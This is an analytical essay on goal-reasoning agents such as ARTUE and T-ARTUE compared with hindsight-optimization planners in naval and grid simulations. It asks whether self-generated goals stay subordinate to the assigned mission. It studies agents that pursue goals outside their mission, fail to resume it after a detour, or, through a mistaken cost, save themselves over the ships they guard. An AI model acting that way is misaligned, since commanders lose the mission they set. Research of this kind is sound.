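Klenk, Molineaux and Aha compared ARTUE with an offline planner and a discrepancy-based replanner. The offline planner makes one plan before the run and carries it out regardless of what happens. The replanner watches for discrepancies, as ARTUE does, but responds by making a new plan for the initial goal. McKenney and Ruml call ARTUE's benchmark algorithms PLAN1 and REPLAN.

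We learn little about goals from the comparison with the offline planner. According to McKenney and Ruml, Molineaux and colleagues claimed that only GDA drops four standard assumptions of planning research at once: that actions have predictable effects, that the world changes only when the agent acts, that changes happen in discrete steps, and that goals stay fixed. An offline planner in the TAO Sandbox can fail because any of the first three is false, as when a ship turns and the helicopter misses it, even if no new goal is needed. Beating this planner mainly shows that it helps to keep observing the world after making a plan.

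The comparison with the replanner is more informative because the replanner can detect that its plan has gone wrong and adapt its route, so ARTUE's advantage over it must come from something else. Unlike the replanner, ARTUE can infer hidden causes and set new goals, which could explain the difference. The researchers reported that ARTUE outperformed both baselines in two kinds of scenarios, which correspond roughly to these abilities. One kind requires reasoning about unobserved objects and facts, and the other presents "opportunities outside the scope of its current mission".

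In scenarios with a hidden enemy, ARTUE's advantage could come entirely from its explanations, because an agent that works out where the enemy must be can avoid it while pursuing the same goal. Scenarios that present an opportunity outside the initial goal are better evidence for goal formation, because an agent that always replans for its initial goal has no reason to take the opportunity, even if it detects it.

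Paredes and Ruml write that planning with a goal reasoner did better than planning without one in all three Battle of Survival scenarios. Klenk, Molineaux and Aha did not claim that it would do better everywhere, and they presented ARTUE's limitations alongside its benefits. If the agent can already see everything relevant and nothing outside the mission is worth doing, replanning should be enough, and ARTUE's extra components could make things worse if an expert has written a principle carelessly.

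The researchers did not set out to study subordination, but both baselines satisfy it trivially because neither can generate its own goals. They never interrupt the mission to hunt a submarine or rescue a crew. ARTUE's higher performance therefore shows that pursuing only the initial goal lowered performance in these scenarios. How much that matters depends on whether the agents' commander would have cared about the lost points.

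### The expert's share in the results

Experts had foreseen all of these surprises, since ARTUE forms a new goal only where an expert has already written a principle. The experiments therefore tested whether ARTUE could recognize a foreseen situation when its current plan had not allowed for it. This is useful because nobody can know beforehand when the submarine will attack.

The researchers call ARTUE domain-independent, and its general procedure can work with both the Sandbox and Battle of Survival, but its principles are specific to each domain. A rule about hunting submarines doesn't help in choosing a titanium deposit, so an expert has to supply new goal rules, new planning methods and a new model of the environment for Battle of Survival. Success in both simulators shows that one architecture can use two different bodies of expert knowledge, but not that good judgment about goals carries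 over between them.

Powell and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2010 study, wrote that goal reasoning in the Sandbox "requires substantial engineering effort". They saw this as a practical limitation and gave it as a motive for building agents that learn their goal rules. For someone concerned about subordination, the effort also has a benefit. Each principle gave a person a chance to ask whether the agent should act on it during a mission, although the procedure didn't require this.

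The researchers could also design the scenarios as they liked. Auslander and colleagues had recommended the Sandbox partly because custom scenarios were easy to create, and wrote that most reasonable ones were limited only by the objectives that researchers could conceive. Researchers can therefore create the kinds of surprise that an agent is supposed to handle. But because the six scenarios were custom-made, they are not a representative sample of naval missions, and ARTUE's results on them don't show how often an officer would find it useful to have an agent that changes its own goals.

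### What the score rewarded

A score can reflect the goal the agent was given or a wider set of outcomes that the designers value. The Scouting score must have at least partly reflected wider outcomes, since the agent earned a reward for destroying a submarine when its starting goal was to identify ships.

To see why this matters, suppose that an agent gets $u$ points for each ship it identifies and $w$ points if it destroys the submarine. Its score is

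$$V = u\,n + w\,d,$$

where $n$ is the number of ships identified and $d$ is 1 if the submarine is destroyed and 0 otherwise. The table compares ARTUE with a replanner in two imaginary versions of Scouting, with $u = 10$ and $w = 30$. In version A, the submarine does little further damage after its first attack. In version B, it sinks another of the replanner's ships and cuts the identification task short.

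| Version and agent | Ships identified | Submarine destroyed | Points for ships only | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, replanner | 6 | no | 60 | 60 |
| A, ARTUE | 4 | yes | 40 | 70 |
| B, replanner | 3 | no | 30 | 30 |
| B, ARTUE | 4 | yes | 40 | 70 |

ARTUE has the higher full score in both versions. In version B it would have won even without the reward for the submarine, because it also did its assigned job better. In version A it did its assigned job worse and won because of that reward. It lost two ships, or 20 points, by hunting the submarine, so it scores higher than the replanner when $w$ is greater than 20. A researcher who set $w$ at 15 would have reported that the replanner was the better agent, although neither agent's behavior had changed.

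A full score is consistent with either version, but the two have opposite implications for whether a self-generated goal stays subordinate to the mission. In version B the goal served the mission, while in version A it replaced part of the mission with something the designers valued more.

The researchers' phrase about opportunities outside the current mission fits version A more naturally. If an agent scores higher for taking such an opportunity, it must be getting credit for something other than the mission, unless the opportunity indirectly helps the mission. Rescuing a crew in Iceberg is probably such a case, since it does nothing for the cargo, but nearly everyone would think less of an agent that sailed past.

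One reasonable defense of this scoring is that a mission goal leaves out much that the commander takes for granted. A captain who orders a helicopter to identify some ships presumably also cares about a submarine that has started to sink them. On this view, the reward in Scouting makes explicit part of the commander's intent that the stated goal omitted, and ARTUE is more faithful to that intent than an agent that keeps identifying ships during a torpedo attack.

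I think this defense works for a submarine attack or a drowning crew, but it changes what the experiments are about.

An expert wrote a preference for hunting submarines into ARTUE's principles, and the researchers built a similar preference into the score. ARTUE did not infer the commander's intent from the order to identify ships. It does well when the two preferences agree, so its performance shows that the expert and the people who designed the score had the same priorities, and that the agent could act on them at the right moment.

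The comparison with the replanner is also uneven for this reason. ARTUE had a principle that made the submarine a target, while the replanner had only its initial goal and no information that the submarine mattered. A human scout with the same narrow order and no briefing might also have kept scouting. A fairer comparison would have given the replanner the wider objective in some form, such as an instruction to identify the ships and destroy any submarine that attacks. The replanner's loss shows that a planner does badly when its goal omits something that the score includes, but not whether the best remedy is a separate component for choosing goals or a more complete goal.

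Powell and colleagues more explicitly treated the expert as the standard of success. They called ARTUE's performance the "optimum" and scored the learning agent as a percentage of it. They described the aim of the learning process as a procedure for choosing goals "that meets the expert's needs". An agent could score 100% on this measure while sacrificing its mission, as long as an agent following the expert's principles would have sacrificed it too.

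This criticism applies less to Resource Gathering and Escort. In Resource Gathering, a nearer deposit yields the same titanium for less travel, so an agent that switches to it does better at the original task. In Escort, defenses protect units that the agent needs anyway. A higher score in these two scenarios is therefore reasonable evidence that the agent's new goals served its mission.

### No scenario punished a distraction

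None of the six scenarios, as these papers describe them, tests what happens when a self-generated goal harms the mission and the agent ought to have ignored the surprise. In each one, the agent does well by responding:

| Scenario | Useful response to the surprise | Relation to the starting goal |
|---|---|---|
| Scouting | destroy the submarine | may protect the scouts, but takes time from identification |
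| Iceberg | take shelter, rescue the crew | shelter protects the cargo ship; the rescue delays it |
| SubHunt | sweep mines, help a ship in distress | sweeping may protect the hunters; helping the ship delays them |
| Resource Gathering | switch to a nearer deposit | achieves the same purpose sooner |
| Escort | deploy defenses | protects the units |
| Exploration | give up an unreachable goal | the goal was already lost |

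Several of these responses delay the mission, but a delay does harm only if time is short. If the cargo in Iceberg can arrive at any time, the agent can spend an hour or two on its new goals, rescuing the crew and waiting out the storm, and still deliver everything.

Responding to a surprise is nearly always right in ARTUE's test scenarios, so they cannot distinguish an agent that weighs its mission properly from one that is easily distracted. A much cruder agent could always pursue the newest goal on its list, then return to its earlier goals. It would hunt the submarine in Scouting, take shelter in Iceberg and defend its units in Escort. It could do nearly as well as ARTUE, except that it might do things in the wrong order when two surprises arrived together, for example by starting a rescue in the middle of the storm. It would still be unreliable, because anything with a matching principle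 could pull it away from its work.

If ARTUE always recalls its helicopter when a submarine appears, an intelligent enemy could exploit this by showing a submarine on one side of the map and moving a ship unseen on the other. The Sandbox's submarines followed preset paths, so they could not plan such a diversion.

In the experiments by Powell and colleagues, each trial of Sub Hunt and Iceberg had different randomly generated conditions, so in a few trials a rescue or a hunt may have set back the agent's original mission far more than usual. An average over many trials would mix these cases with the much larger number in which the detour was worthwhile. To learn anything about subordination from the harmful cases, a researcher would have to pick them out and check what the agent did.

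A direct test would need only small changes to Scouting. The researchers could run it in three versions with the same starting goal and the same attack:

- The submarine stays close to the agent's ships and will sink more of them unless the agent destroys it.
- The submarine leaves after one attack and poses no further danger.
- The submarine leaves, and the last unidentified ship will be out of reach within the hour.

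They would record the number of ships identified separately from what happens to the submarine. An agent whose goals are subordinate to its mission should hunt in the first version and keep scouting in the third. It could do either in the second, depending on how much time it has to spare.

With a single principle that ranks the hunt above the mission goal, ARTUE would probably hunt in all three versions, while the replanner would keep scouting. ARTUE should therefore identify more ships than the replanner in the first version and fewer in the third.

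## A planner that pursues one fixed objective

An agent could pass this test if it worked out the downsides of each course of action in its situation. Paredes and Ruml, and later McKenney and Ruml, argue that a planner can do this without a goal reasoner. The designers put everything they care about into one objective before the run, and the planner looks for the actions that best achieve it.

The designers replace the list of goals with a list of costs, such as one amount for a lost cargo ship and another for each move. The agent's only goal is to keep the total low. It also keeps a belief state, a record of the situations consistent with its observations so far. McKenney and Ruml argue that the belief state performs the functions of GDA's discrepancy detector and explanation generator, and that goal formation and goal management happen implicitly as the planner minimizes cost.

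This is one way to give the replanner the fuller objective it lacked in ARTUE's experiments. If the objective includes a penalty for a torpedoed ship, the agent has a reason to deal with the submarine even though nobody gave it that goal.

### Hindsight optimization

Both pairs of researchers used a method called hindsight optimization. According to McKenney (2023), in *General-Purpose Planning Algorithms In Partially-Observable Stochastic Games*, engineers developed it in 2000 to control communication networks, and programs for the card games bridge and Skat use the same idea under another name. Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, brought it into planning research. On each turn, the agent does the following:

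1. It samples $N$ possible worlds from its belief state. Each sample fills in every unknown, such as the number and positions of the submarines, and settles future chance events in advance.
2. It tries one of its available actions in every sampled world.
3. From each resulting state, it finds the cheapest sequence of further actions, looking $H$ steps ahead. Nothing in a sampled world is uncertain, so an ordinary planner can do this.
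4. It averages the total costs over the sampled worlds, then repeats the calculation for each of the other actions.
5. It carries out the action with the lowest average, updates its belief state with what it observes, and starts again.

If $s_1^{(j)}$ is the current state in the $j$-th sampled world and $C(s,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, the estimated cost of a first action $a$ is

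$$\hat Q(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\, C\big(s_1^{(j)},a\big) + \min_{a_2,\dots,a_{H+1}} \sum_{i=2}^{H+1} C\big(s_i^{(j)},a_i\big) \right],$$

and the agent takes the action with the smallest $\hat Q(a)$.

The position of the minimum in this formula makes the method an approximation. Ideally, the agent would look for the plan with the lowest average cost over all the worlds. Burns, Benton and colleagues, in *Anticipatory On-Line Planning* (2012), explain that an exact answer requires an average for each of exponentially many plans. Hindsight optimization reverses the order, finding the best plan for each world separately and then averaging their costs:

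$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\text{plan}} \text{cost}\Big] \;\le\; \min_{\text{plan}} \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}\big].$$

The left side can't be larger, because the best plan for one known world costs no more in that world than a plan that has to work in all of them. The method is therefore optimistic, estimating the cost of an action as if the agent will know everything from the next turn onward.

### Harvester World

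Paredes and Ruml built a grid game, Harvester World, to reproduce the three Battle of Survival scenarios. The agent controls a harvester and a defender. It earns 50 points for delivering food to its base, loses 1 point for each move of either unit, and loses 10 whenever the harvester shares a cell with an enemy. The harvester can't see food until it enters the same cell, and it can't see an enemy more than one cell away, but the agent knows the rule the enemy follows when it moves.

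In the Resource Gathering test, the harvester set out for food at position 7 in a ten-cell corridor, found other food at position 4, and took that back to base. Paredes and Ruml conclude that a planner can recognize an opportunity as well as a system with a goal reasoner can. But the game's rules make this an easy test. An empty harvester automatically picks up any food in its cell and then can't pick up more, so it had no reason to continue to position 7.

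The Escort test is more impressive. Paredes and Ruml ran ten versions with different starting positions for 100 steps each, and the planner sampled ten worlds at every step. In the step they illustrate, the agent sent the defender out with the harvester before seeing any enemy, because in some of the sampled worlds an enemy was waiting and the defender would keep it away. The agent loses 1 point for moving the defender one more cell and 10 points for a meeting with the enemy, so the extra cell is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a meeting by more than 10 percentage points. An agent that forms a goal only after an expectation fails would have had to wait for the first attack.

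In the Explore test, obstacles that the agent could not initially see cut off one of two food sources. The agent ran into them, gave up on that source and went to the other. It had no rule for dropping goals, but with no route left, no plan involving that food could raise the total. Because the planner looked only ten steps ahead, it would have treated reachable food that was too far away in much the same way.

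The researchers tested Resource Gathering and Explore on one map each and did not compare their planner with any other agent. A few successful runs are enough to support their main point, that an agent can behave in these ways without a separate goal reasoner, but not to show how often it would succeed or whether it would outscore ARTUE.

How far the planner did without goals is also debatable. To save time, it considered only a few large steps that the researchers had chosen for each scenario, such as "move both the harvester and the defender to a food". These steps look a lot like the goals an expert would write for ARTUE, except that nobody ranked them, because the planner worked out the best order from the points. Paredes and Ruml accept that their agent reasons about goals in this sense, and object only to the claim that it needs a separate component to do so.

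### Navy Defense

McKenney and Ruml examined the argument in Navy Defense, a game closer to the TAO Sandbox. The agent is a Navy ship that protects cargo ships from hidden submarines on a grid. Every vessel has two units of health, so a second strike sinks it. The cargo ships follow fixed rectangular routes. On each turn the Navy ship can stay still or move one space, and it then automatically damages every submarine within one space, which is also the range of its sonar. It knows the maximum number of submarines but not the actual number.

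The costs are as follows:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Navy ship moves one space | 1 |
| Navy ship takes a hit and survives | 10 |
| Navy ship sinks | 40 |
| Cargo ship takes a hit and survives | 20 |
| Cargo ship sinks | 80 |

The agent earns nothing for sinking a submarine, unlike in ARTUE's Scouting scenario. It therefore has a reason to attack one only if doing so is likely to prevent damage to the ships.

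The researchers generated 200 random worlds, each a 7-by-7 grid with four cargo ships and one to three submarines. They ran each agent three times in every world, for 30 steps a run. The hindsight planner kept 30 possible states in its belief state, sampled 30 worlds per decision and looked five steps ahead. They compared it with these agents:

| Agent | Behavior |
|---|---|
| Static | never moves |
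| Random | picks actions at random |
| Patrol, clockwise and counterclockwise | sails around a fixed rectangle |
| Reactive, clockwise and counterclockwise | patrols, but moves to protect a nearby cargo ship after an attack and then adjusts its route |
| Paranoid | plans in sampled worlds, but never learns where the submarines are |
| Omniscient | uses the same planner, but sees every submarine |

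Hindsight optimization had a lower average cost than every agent except Omniscient, which has information that no real agent could have. Paranoid also had a much lower average cost than Reactive, so planning against imaginary submarines worked much better than responding to real attacks by a fixed rule, even though Paranoid never learned from what it saw.

The hindsight agent also began to patrol, although nobody had given it a goal or a rule for patrolling. In another run, its belief state contained no submarines, so it stayed still to avoid the penalty for moving. When submarines attacked both cargo ships at once, it revised its beliefs and started to defend the ships. Its objective was the same before and after the attack, though an observer might say it had adopted a new goal.

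It did all this with a faulty model of its opponents. The agent assumed that a submarine picks a cargo ship at random and hunts it until the ship sinks, but the submarines actually switched to whichever ship they could intercept sooner. This counts in the method's favor, because an agent at sea would never have a perfect model of an enemy.

### When the ship leaves its station

A simplified case shows how these costs could lead the Navy ship to leave one cargo ship for another. Suppose the Navy ship is guarding cargo ship A, and cargo ship B is two moves out of sonar range. Both cargo ships are undamaged and stationary. There is at most one submarine, which retreats when the Navy ship comes within range. The submarine will first strike at the end of the second turn if it is near B, or as soon as the Navy ship leaves if it is near A.

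The planner compares two first actions, staying for a turn and moving toward B. After that first action, it assumes the best possible play in each sampled world:

| Sampled world | Stay this turn | Move toward B this turn |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine near B | 22 (two moves, one hit on B) | 2 (two moves, no hit) |
| Submarine near A | 0 | 22 (leave, one hit on A, return) |
| No submarine nearby | 0 | 1 (one unnecessary move) |

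Let $p$ be the share of sampled worlds with a submarine near B, and $q$ the share with one near A. The ship leaves A when moving has the lower average cost:

$$2p + 22q + (1-p-q) < 22p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p - q > \tfrac{1}{21}.$$

With 30 sampled worlds, the ship leaves if at least two more of them have a submarine near B than near A. If $q$ is 0.2, $p$ has to be above about 0.25.

Now suppose that B has already taken one hit, so the next strike will sink it. If the submarine is near B and the Navy ship stays for a turn, the cost is 80, and the condition becomes

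$$2p + 22q + (1-p-q) < 80p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 79p - 21q > 1.$$

With $q$ still at 0.2, the ship leaves once $p$ exceeds about 0.07. Just above that threshold, it would leave A for B even though a submarine is almost three times as likely to be near A, because B has much more to lose. With fixed intensities, an expert would need a separate principle for a damaged ship and others for different distances and probabilities, whereas this planner includes all of these factors in the same sum.

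### ARTUE was not in the experiment

McKenney and Ruml make a fair objection to ARTUE's ablation study, which they support with an analogy. An engine stops working if someone removes its carburetor, but fuel injection or an electric motor might do the job better.

McKenney and Ruml also write that hindsight optimization "works just as well as GDA", but they did not run ARTUE or any other GDA agent. Hindsight optimization beat Patrol and Reactive, which they describe as similar to the offline planner and the replanner that ARTUE had beaten in its own experiments. These results don't show whether hindsight optimization or ARTUE is better. Patrol and Reactive are also cruder than the agents ARTUE faced, because Patrol follows a set route and Reactive follows a simple rule, while ARTUE's opponents searched for a plan.

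The game is much simpler than the Sandbox. The Navy ship has at most five actions per turn and unlimited time to choose one, because the world stands still while it plans. With the settings in the experiment, the planner has to consider up to

$$5 \times 30 \times 5^5 = 468{,}750$$

combinations of first action, sampled world and later actions, before any shortcuts. With 20 actions per turn, the same calculation gives almost two billion. An agent in the Sandbox commands several ships and aircraft, which move continuously while it plans. Yoon, Ruml and colleagues, in *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for On-line Probabilistic Planning* (2010), themselves describe the method as "computationally very expensive".

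The planner was fast enough on a small grid, finishing a 30-step run in under two seconds in McKenney's tests. Looking more than five steps ahead or sampling more than 30 worlds made no clear difference to the cost. McKenney acknowledges that real submarines would probably try to sink the Navy ship first, whereas those in the game attack it only when they have no other choice.

Paredes and Ruml suggest using several planners at different levels of detail for very large problems, such as those that battalion commanders and emergency responders face, because they don't expect a single planner to cope. A high-level planner might choose "rescue survivors" as one of its actions, and a lower-level planner would treat that action as its goal. The lower-level planner would receive its goals from another component, much as ARTUE's planner does. But each goal would come from a plan for the overall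 objective, so a person could trace it back to its purpose.

### A planner with no reason to look

Hindsight optimization has a more basic weakness, which matters a good deal for hunting submarines. It assigns no value to gathering information, because the planner already has complete information in every sampled world. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, give the example of a drone looking for a car in a grid of nine cells. The drone can climb and see all the cells at once, for a penalty of 2, or fly to a neighboring cell, for a penalty of 1. Climbing first is the sensible choice, but a planner that already has the car's position in each sampled world counts the climb as a waste.

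Arora and colleagues also use a textbook puzzle in which an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Opening the safe door earns a reward of 100, and the other earns nothing. Listening reveals where the tiger is but reduces the reward by 1, so an agent that listens first ends up with 99, while one that guesses averages 50. They conclude that hindsight optimization will guess.

The version in Navy Defense would listen, but for a bad reason. It fixes the first action and then plans with full knowledge, so it scores listening at 99 and opening either door at 50. The score for listening doesn't depend on what the agent would hear. If the agent could also wait for free, waiting would score 100, because the planner assumes that the agent will know the right door on the next turn anyway. The agent would therefore keep waiting without learning which door is right.

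Navy Defense largely hides this weakness because the sonar works on every turn, so the ship never has to choose between searching and doing something else. In Scouting, where searching takes time, a hindsight planner would assign no value to the search itself, though its patrols might still come across submarines. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) describes a similar effect in QMDP, a related shortcut that also assumes the uncertainty will soon disappear, so that any reduction in uncertainty is "merely incidental".

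A better planner could take the value of information into account, so none of this shows that an agent needs a goal reasoner. McKenney and Ruml suggest POMCP, a planner that simulates future observations as well as future actions. It converges on the best action if it has enough time and a correct belief state. When time is limited, it has a milder form of the same problem, according to *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024). Gathering information delays the reward, so POMCP often simulates such actions too few times to find that they lead to a higher reward.

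### A reply from goal-reasoning researchers

Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues (2022) responded to this criticism in *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems*. Two of the five authors worked at the NRL. They cite Paredes and Ruml among several scholars who doubt that GDA is a distinct kind of problem, and they concede part of the point. They write that GDA research has proceeded with "a conflicted understanding" of the problem it is supposed to solve. Nobody could yet say precisely when a situation calls for a new goal and when a new plan is enough.

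Cardona-Rivera and colleagues separate changing goals from uncertainty. They argue that goal-driven autonomy differs from planning only in dropping the assumption that goals stay fixed. Their example is an adventure game in which the player can see everything relevant, nothing happens by chance, and other characters hand out quests. An ordinary planner can work out how to complete a quest, but it has no systematic way to take on a new one.

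They therefore define rules for changing goals that work like rules for actions, each with preconditions, goals to add and goals to delete. They also propose that an agent reconsider its goals when any condition it must maintain no longer holds. These proposals make the disagreement much clearer but don't settle it, because they ran no experiment and leave open whether every GDA problem can be turned into a planning problem.

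Burns and colleagues treated the arrival of new requests as a planning problem. In their task, drones on a 7-by-7 grid receive requests to observe strips of land while still working on earlier ones. The researchers included the outstanding requests in the state and used hindsight optimization to sample future requests, so that the drones could move toward places where work was likely to appear. In well over three quarters of the runs, their planner did better than one that waited for each request.

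But Burns and colleagues had given the planner the probability of each kind of request, and had set the rewards high enough to make every request worth serving. The fixed objective covered goals that arrived during the run because someone had assigned them values beforehand. If a character in an adventure game asks for something that the designers never valued, a planner of this kind gets no reward for helping. ARTUE has the same gap when an unexpected event matches none of its principles, so both designs depend on what people foresaw.

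### The cost function as the mission

The most important feature of this design for subordination is that the agent has no second goal to put above the first. Patrolling, driving off a submarine and abandoning a ship that it can't save are an observer's descriptions of whichever available actions have the lowest expected cost. The agent recalculates everything on every turn, so it doesn't need a rule for returning to its mission after a detour. If a patrol stops lowering the expected cost, the agent stops patrolling. It can give up on a particular cargo ship, but it can't drop the objective itself.

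This protection covers only what the designers put into the costs. Leaving shipwrecked sailors in the water has no cost in Navy Defense, so the ship would not make even one extra move to rescue them. McKenney and Ruml mention rescue as a possible extension, but they would have to decide how many points a crew is worth compared with the 80 for a cargo ship. The game also has no cost for sinking the wrong vessel, since every submarine in it is hostile. A Sandbox player has to work out which ships are enemies, and an agent without such a cost would have no reason to identify them carefully.

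Mistakes in the numbers matter as much as omissions. McKenney and Ruml set the penalty for losing the cargo ship at twice that for losing the Navy ship, so that the agent would sacrifice itself if one of the two had to sink on the last turn. If someone had mistakenly entered too low a penalty for the cargo ship, such as 30, the agent would save itself instead. The agent could not detect the error, because it has no other statement of the mission to check the penalties against. In ARTUE, a person can at least see a mission goal on the list while the agent works on something else.

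A planner with correct costs can also choose badly if it doesn't look far enough ahead. Suppose that early in a run, the Navy ship can save one damaged cargo ship by letting a submarine sink it instead. Over the next few turns this looks like a good trade, because it loses 40 points to save 80. But it leaves the other three cargo ships undefended for the rest of the run. If they are undamaged, sinking all three would lose 300 points, and most of that loss could fall beyond the five steps the planner considers.

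The belief state is a further source of error, because a poor model of the enemy can lead the agent to put its ship in the wrong place even if its cost function is perfect. McKenney replaced the 30 sampled possibilities with an exact calculation over more than 15 million states and found no improvement in the average cost. He suspected either a bug or the agent's faulty model of the submarines, since precise probabilities are of little use if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

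A person reviewing this agent before a run would only have to read five costs, fewer than the principles an expert writes for ARTUE. But the agent's behavior is hard to predict from them. None of the costs refers to patrolling, and only simulations revealed that the agent does it. The costs also imply trade-offs that a commander might reject. Losing an undamaged cargo ship adds 100 points, 20 for the first hit and 80 for the second, while a move adds 1. The Navy ship will therefore stay where it is if moving would lower the chance of such a loss by less than one percentage point, even when moving is the only way it could help.

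## Agents that learned goal rules or relied on built-in motives

ARTUE and the cost-minimizing planner both depend on people to specify, before the run, what matters and how much. Two successors of ARTUE reduced this work. T-ARTUE (Trainable ARTUE) learned its goal rules by asking an expert questions during training and taking corrections afterwards. M-ARTUE (Motivated ARTUE) weighed possible goals by a few general motives, such as exploring new ground, which its designers meant to reuse in any domain. Experts did not fix the mission's rank in advance for either agent, so whether T-ARTUE stuck to its mission depended on its training, and whether M-ARTUE did depended on the balance between its motives.

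### Cases in place of principles

Powell and colleagues replaced ARTUE's expert-written principles with case-based reasoning, in which a program handles a new situation by finding a similar one in its memory and reusing the old solution. Each of T-ARTUE's cases has two parts:

$$c = (\text{problem},\ \text{solution}), \qquad \text{problem} = \{s, d, e\}, \qquad \text{solution} = \{g, i\}.$$

The problem records the state $s$, the discrepancy $d$ and the explanation $e$ at the time of a past decision. The solution records the goal $g$ that was right in that situation and its intensity $i$.

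Every literal in a stored problem has a weight, which starts at 1. When a new discrepancy arises, T-ARTUE compares the new problem $q$ with each case $c$ by adding up the weights of the literals they share:

$$\text{sim}(q,c) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{k \in c} w_k\,\mathbf{1}[k \in q], \qquad W = \sum_{k \in c} w_k.$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. Another formula adjusts it for intensity so that a poorly matched case with high intensity can't override a well-matched case with low intensity. T-ARTUE then adopts the goal of the best case.

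With equal weights, this comparison works badly, so T-ARTUE mostly has to learn which literals to ignore. For example, a case stored during a storm might have 50 literals and the goal `(sheltered ship1)`. At the next storm the ships and aircraft are somewhere else, so the new state might share only ten literals with the case, one of them `(storm-signs)`. The similarity is 10/50, or 0.2, and a calm day with ten matching positions would score just as high. If training leaves the weight of `(storm-signs)` at 1 and cuts the other 49 to 0.01, the second storm scores 1.09/1.49, about 0.73, and the calm day about 0.07. These numbers are illustrative and leave out the adjustment for intensity.

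The formula divides by the weights of the stored case, so a literal that appears only in the new problem has no effect on the score. This matters for the mission because a distress call that no stored case mentions doesn't lower the current situation's similarity to a stored case of routine sailing.

### Questions during training

T-ARTUE is more likely to ask an expert for help when its best case is a poor match. At the start it has no cases, so it always asks. It shows the expert a description of the state and a list of the goal types its planner can accept. The expert answers with one goal and its intensity, and T-ARTUE stores the answer as a new case.

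T-ARTUE can ask its expert only about the situation it is in, because the simulation determines what happens next. If no ship sinks during training, the agent never asks about rescue. Other programs that choose their own training questions can usually pick the most instructive example from a large pool.

Once T-ARTUE has several cases with the same goal, it can propose a general rule and ask the expert to confirm it. It finds candidates using Apriori, an algorithm that searches for items that often occur together, which here are literals. T-ARTUE takes the longest combinations that appear in at least three cases with the same goal and turns them into rules such as "if there are signs of a storm, select the goal of sheltering ship1". Because it keeps the longest combinations, it may well propose a rule that is too narrow. For example, if the helicopter happened to be in the same place during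 three storms, its position would become part of the condition.

The expert can confirm any of the proposed rules. T-ARTUE then finds every case that matches a confirmed rule and gradually moves each of that case's weights toward the share of confirmed rules that contain the corresponding literal. An expert who rejects all the rules must supply the right goal and intensity, which creates another case.

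A person therefore still decides which goals the agent should form in the situations that come up in training. An expert writing a principle for ARTUE specifies when it applies, whereas an expert answering T-ARTUE's question judges only one situation, and the agent works out which others are similar. The confirmation step gives the expert some control over that generalization, but only for the rules that T-ARTUE selects to show.

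### Corrections after a run

After a run, the expert can review and criticize T-ARTUE's decisions. For each decision, T-ARTUE shows the goal it chose and the literals that influenced the choice. The expert can recommend a different goal, or accept the goal and object to the reasons for it.

In an example from Powell and colleagues, T-ARTUE seeks shelter because of the storm signs and the helicopter's two coordinates. Sheltering is correct, but the helicopter's position is irrelevant. The expert marks `(storm-signs)` as the only relevant literal, and T-ARTUE turns this into a rule and adjusts its weights as it would after a confirmation. This kind of criticism catches an error that could otherwise go unnoticed until a storm arrived with the helicopter elsewhere, when the agent might fail to take shelter.

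If the expert recommends a different goal, T-ARTUE infers how the situation differed from the case it had used. It forms rules from the differences and changes its weights accordingly. Nobody confirms these changes at the time, so a correction can introduce a new mistake while removing an old one. The expert may correct the changes after a later run.

### Failing to resume the voyage after a rescue

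In one scenario, T-ARTUE has to rescue the crew of a foundered vessel, ship2, and then take its own ship to port. Early in training, it carries out the rescue but doesn't recognize that it has finished, and it keeps the goal `(rescue ship2)` instead of switching to `(at ship1 destination)` as it should.

This can happen because the similarity formula ignores literals that a case lacks. After the rescue, the state contains a new literal, `(rescued ship2)`, but it doesn't count against the rescue case. It also doesn't count in favor of the voyage if the voyage cases come from earlier in the run, before anybody needed rescuing. Almost nothing else in the state has changed, so the rescue case still fits very well.

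The table gives illustrative numbers for this, again without the adjustment for intensity. Each case has 50 literals. After training, the rescue case depends mainly on the literal for ship2 foundering, which is no longer true. The voyage case now comes from the expert's correction and depends mainly on `(rescued ship2)`. All other weights are 0.01.

| | Rescue case | Voyage case |
|---|---|---|
| Literals shared with the state after the rescue | 44 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
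| Similarity with equal weights | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Similarity after training | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The untrained agent is also unlikely to ask for help. If the chance that it asks is one minus the similarity, that chance is only 12% here, so the agent would usually stay with the rescue instead of returning to its mission, even though no other goal outranks the mission. In the torpedo trace, ARTUE could go back to identifying ships if the mission goal stayed on its list and it learned that the submarine was gone. T-ARTUE would also need to learn from examples how to recognize the end of a detour.

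The same mechanism can also make the agent continue its mission when it should do something else. The cargo-carrying agent ignores a nearby ship's request for assistance because it has learned to resume its delivery when a storm passes and doesn't treat the request as a significant difference. T-ARTUE has no general rule that a detour should end when it has served its purpose, or that some duties come before the mission. It learns a separate response for each situation, and it learns to resume a mission in the same way as it learns to shelter from a storm.

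### Thirty training runs with an automated expert

Powell and colleagues trained T-ARTUE on two scenarios, Sub Hunt and Iceberg. For each scenario, they ran a 30-trial training sequence ten times with different random seeds. Programs they called oracles answered the questions and provided the criticism, so no naval officer took part. They measured T-ARTUE's performance against ARTUE's.

| | Sub Hunt | Iceberg |
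|---|---|---|
| Trials before T-ARTUE held 90% of ARTUE's performance | 5 | 15 |
| Average number of questions per training sequence | 26.9 | 11.2 |
| Timing of the questions | spread fairly evenly | 90% in the first ten trials |

In Iceberg, T-ARTUE asked about ten questions in the first ten trials and about one in the remaining twenty. In Sub Hunt, it asked almost one per trial. Surprisingly, it learned faster in Sub Hunt, and Powell and colleagues left the causes of the difference for later research. The questions themselves may partly explain it, since an agent that keeps meeting unfamiliar combinations of mines and submarines asks more often, and each answer spares it a mistake. If so, T-ARTUE was less independent in Sub Hunt than its high score suggests.

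The number of questions also understates the expert's work because it leaves out the corrections. In the main test, the oracle criticized every mistake after every trial. The test shows that T-ARTUE can learn from consistent answers, but an officer who had to judge long state descriptions would probably be a less reliable teacher than an oracle, which doesn't get tired or contradict itself.

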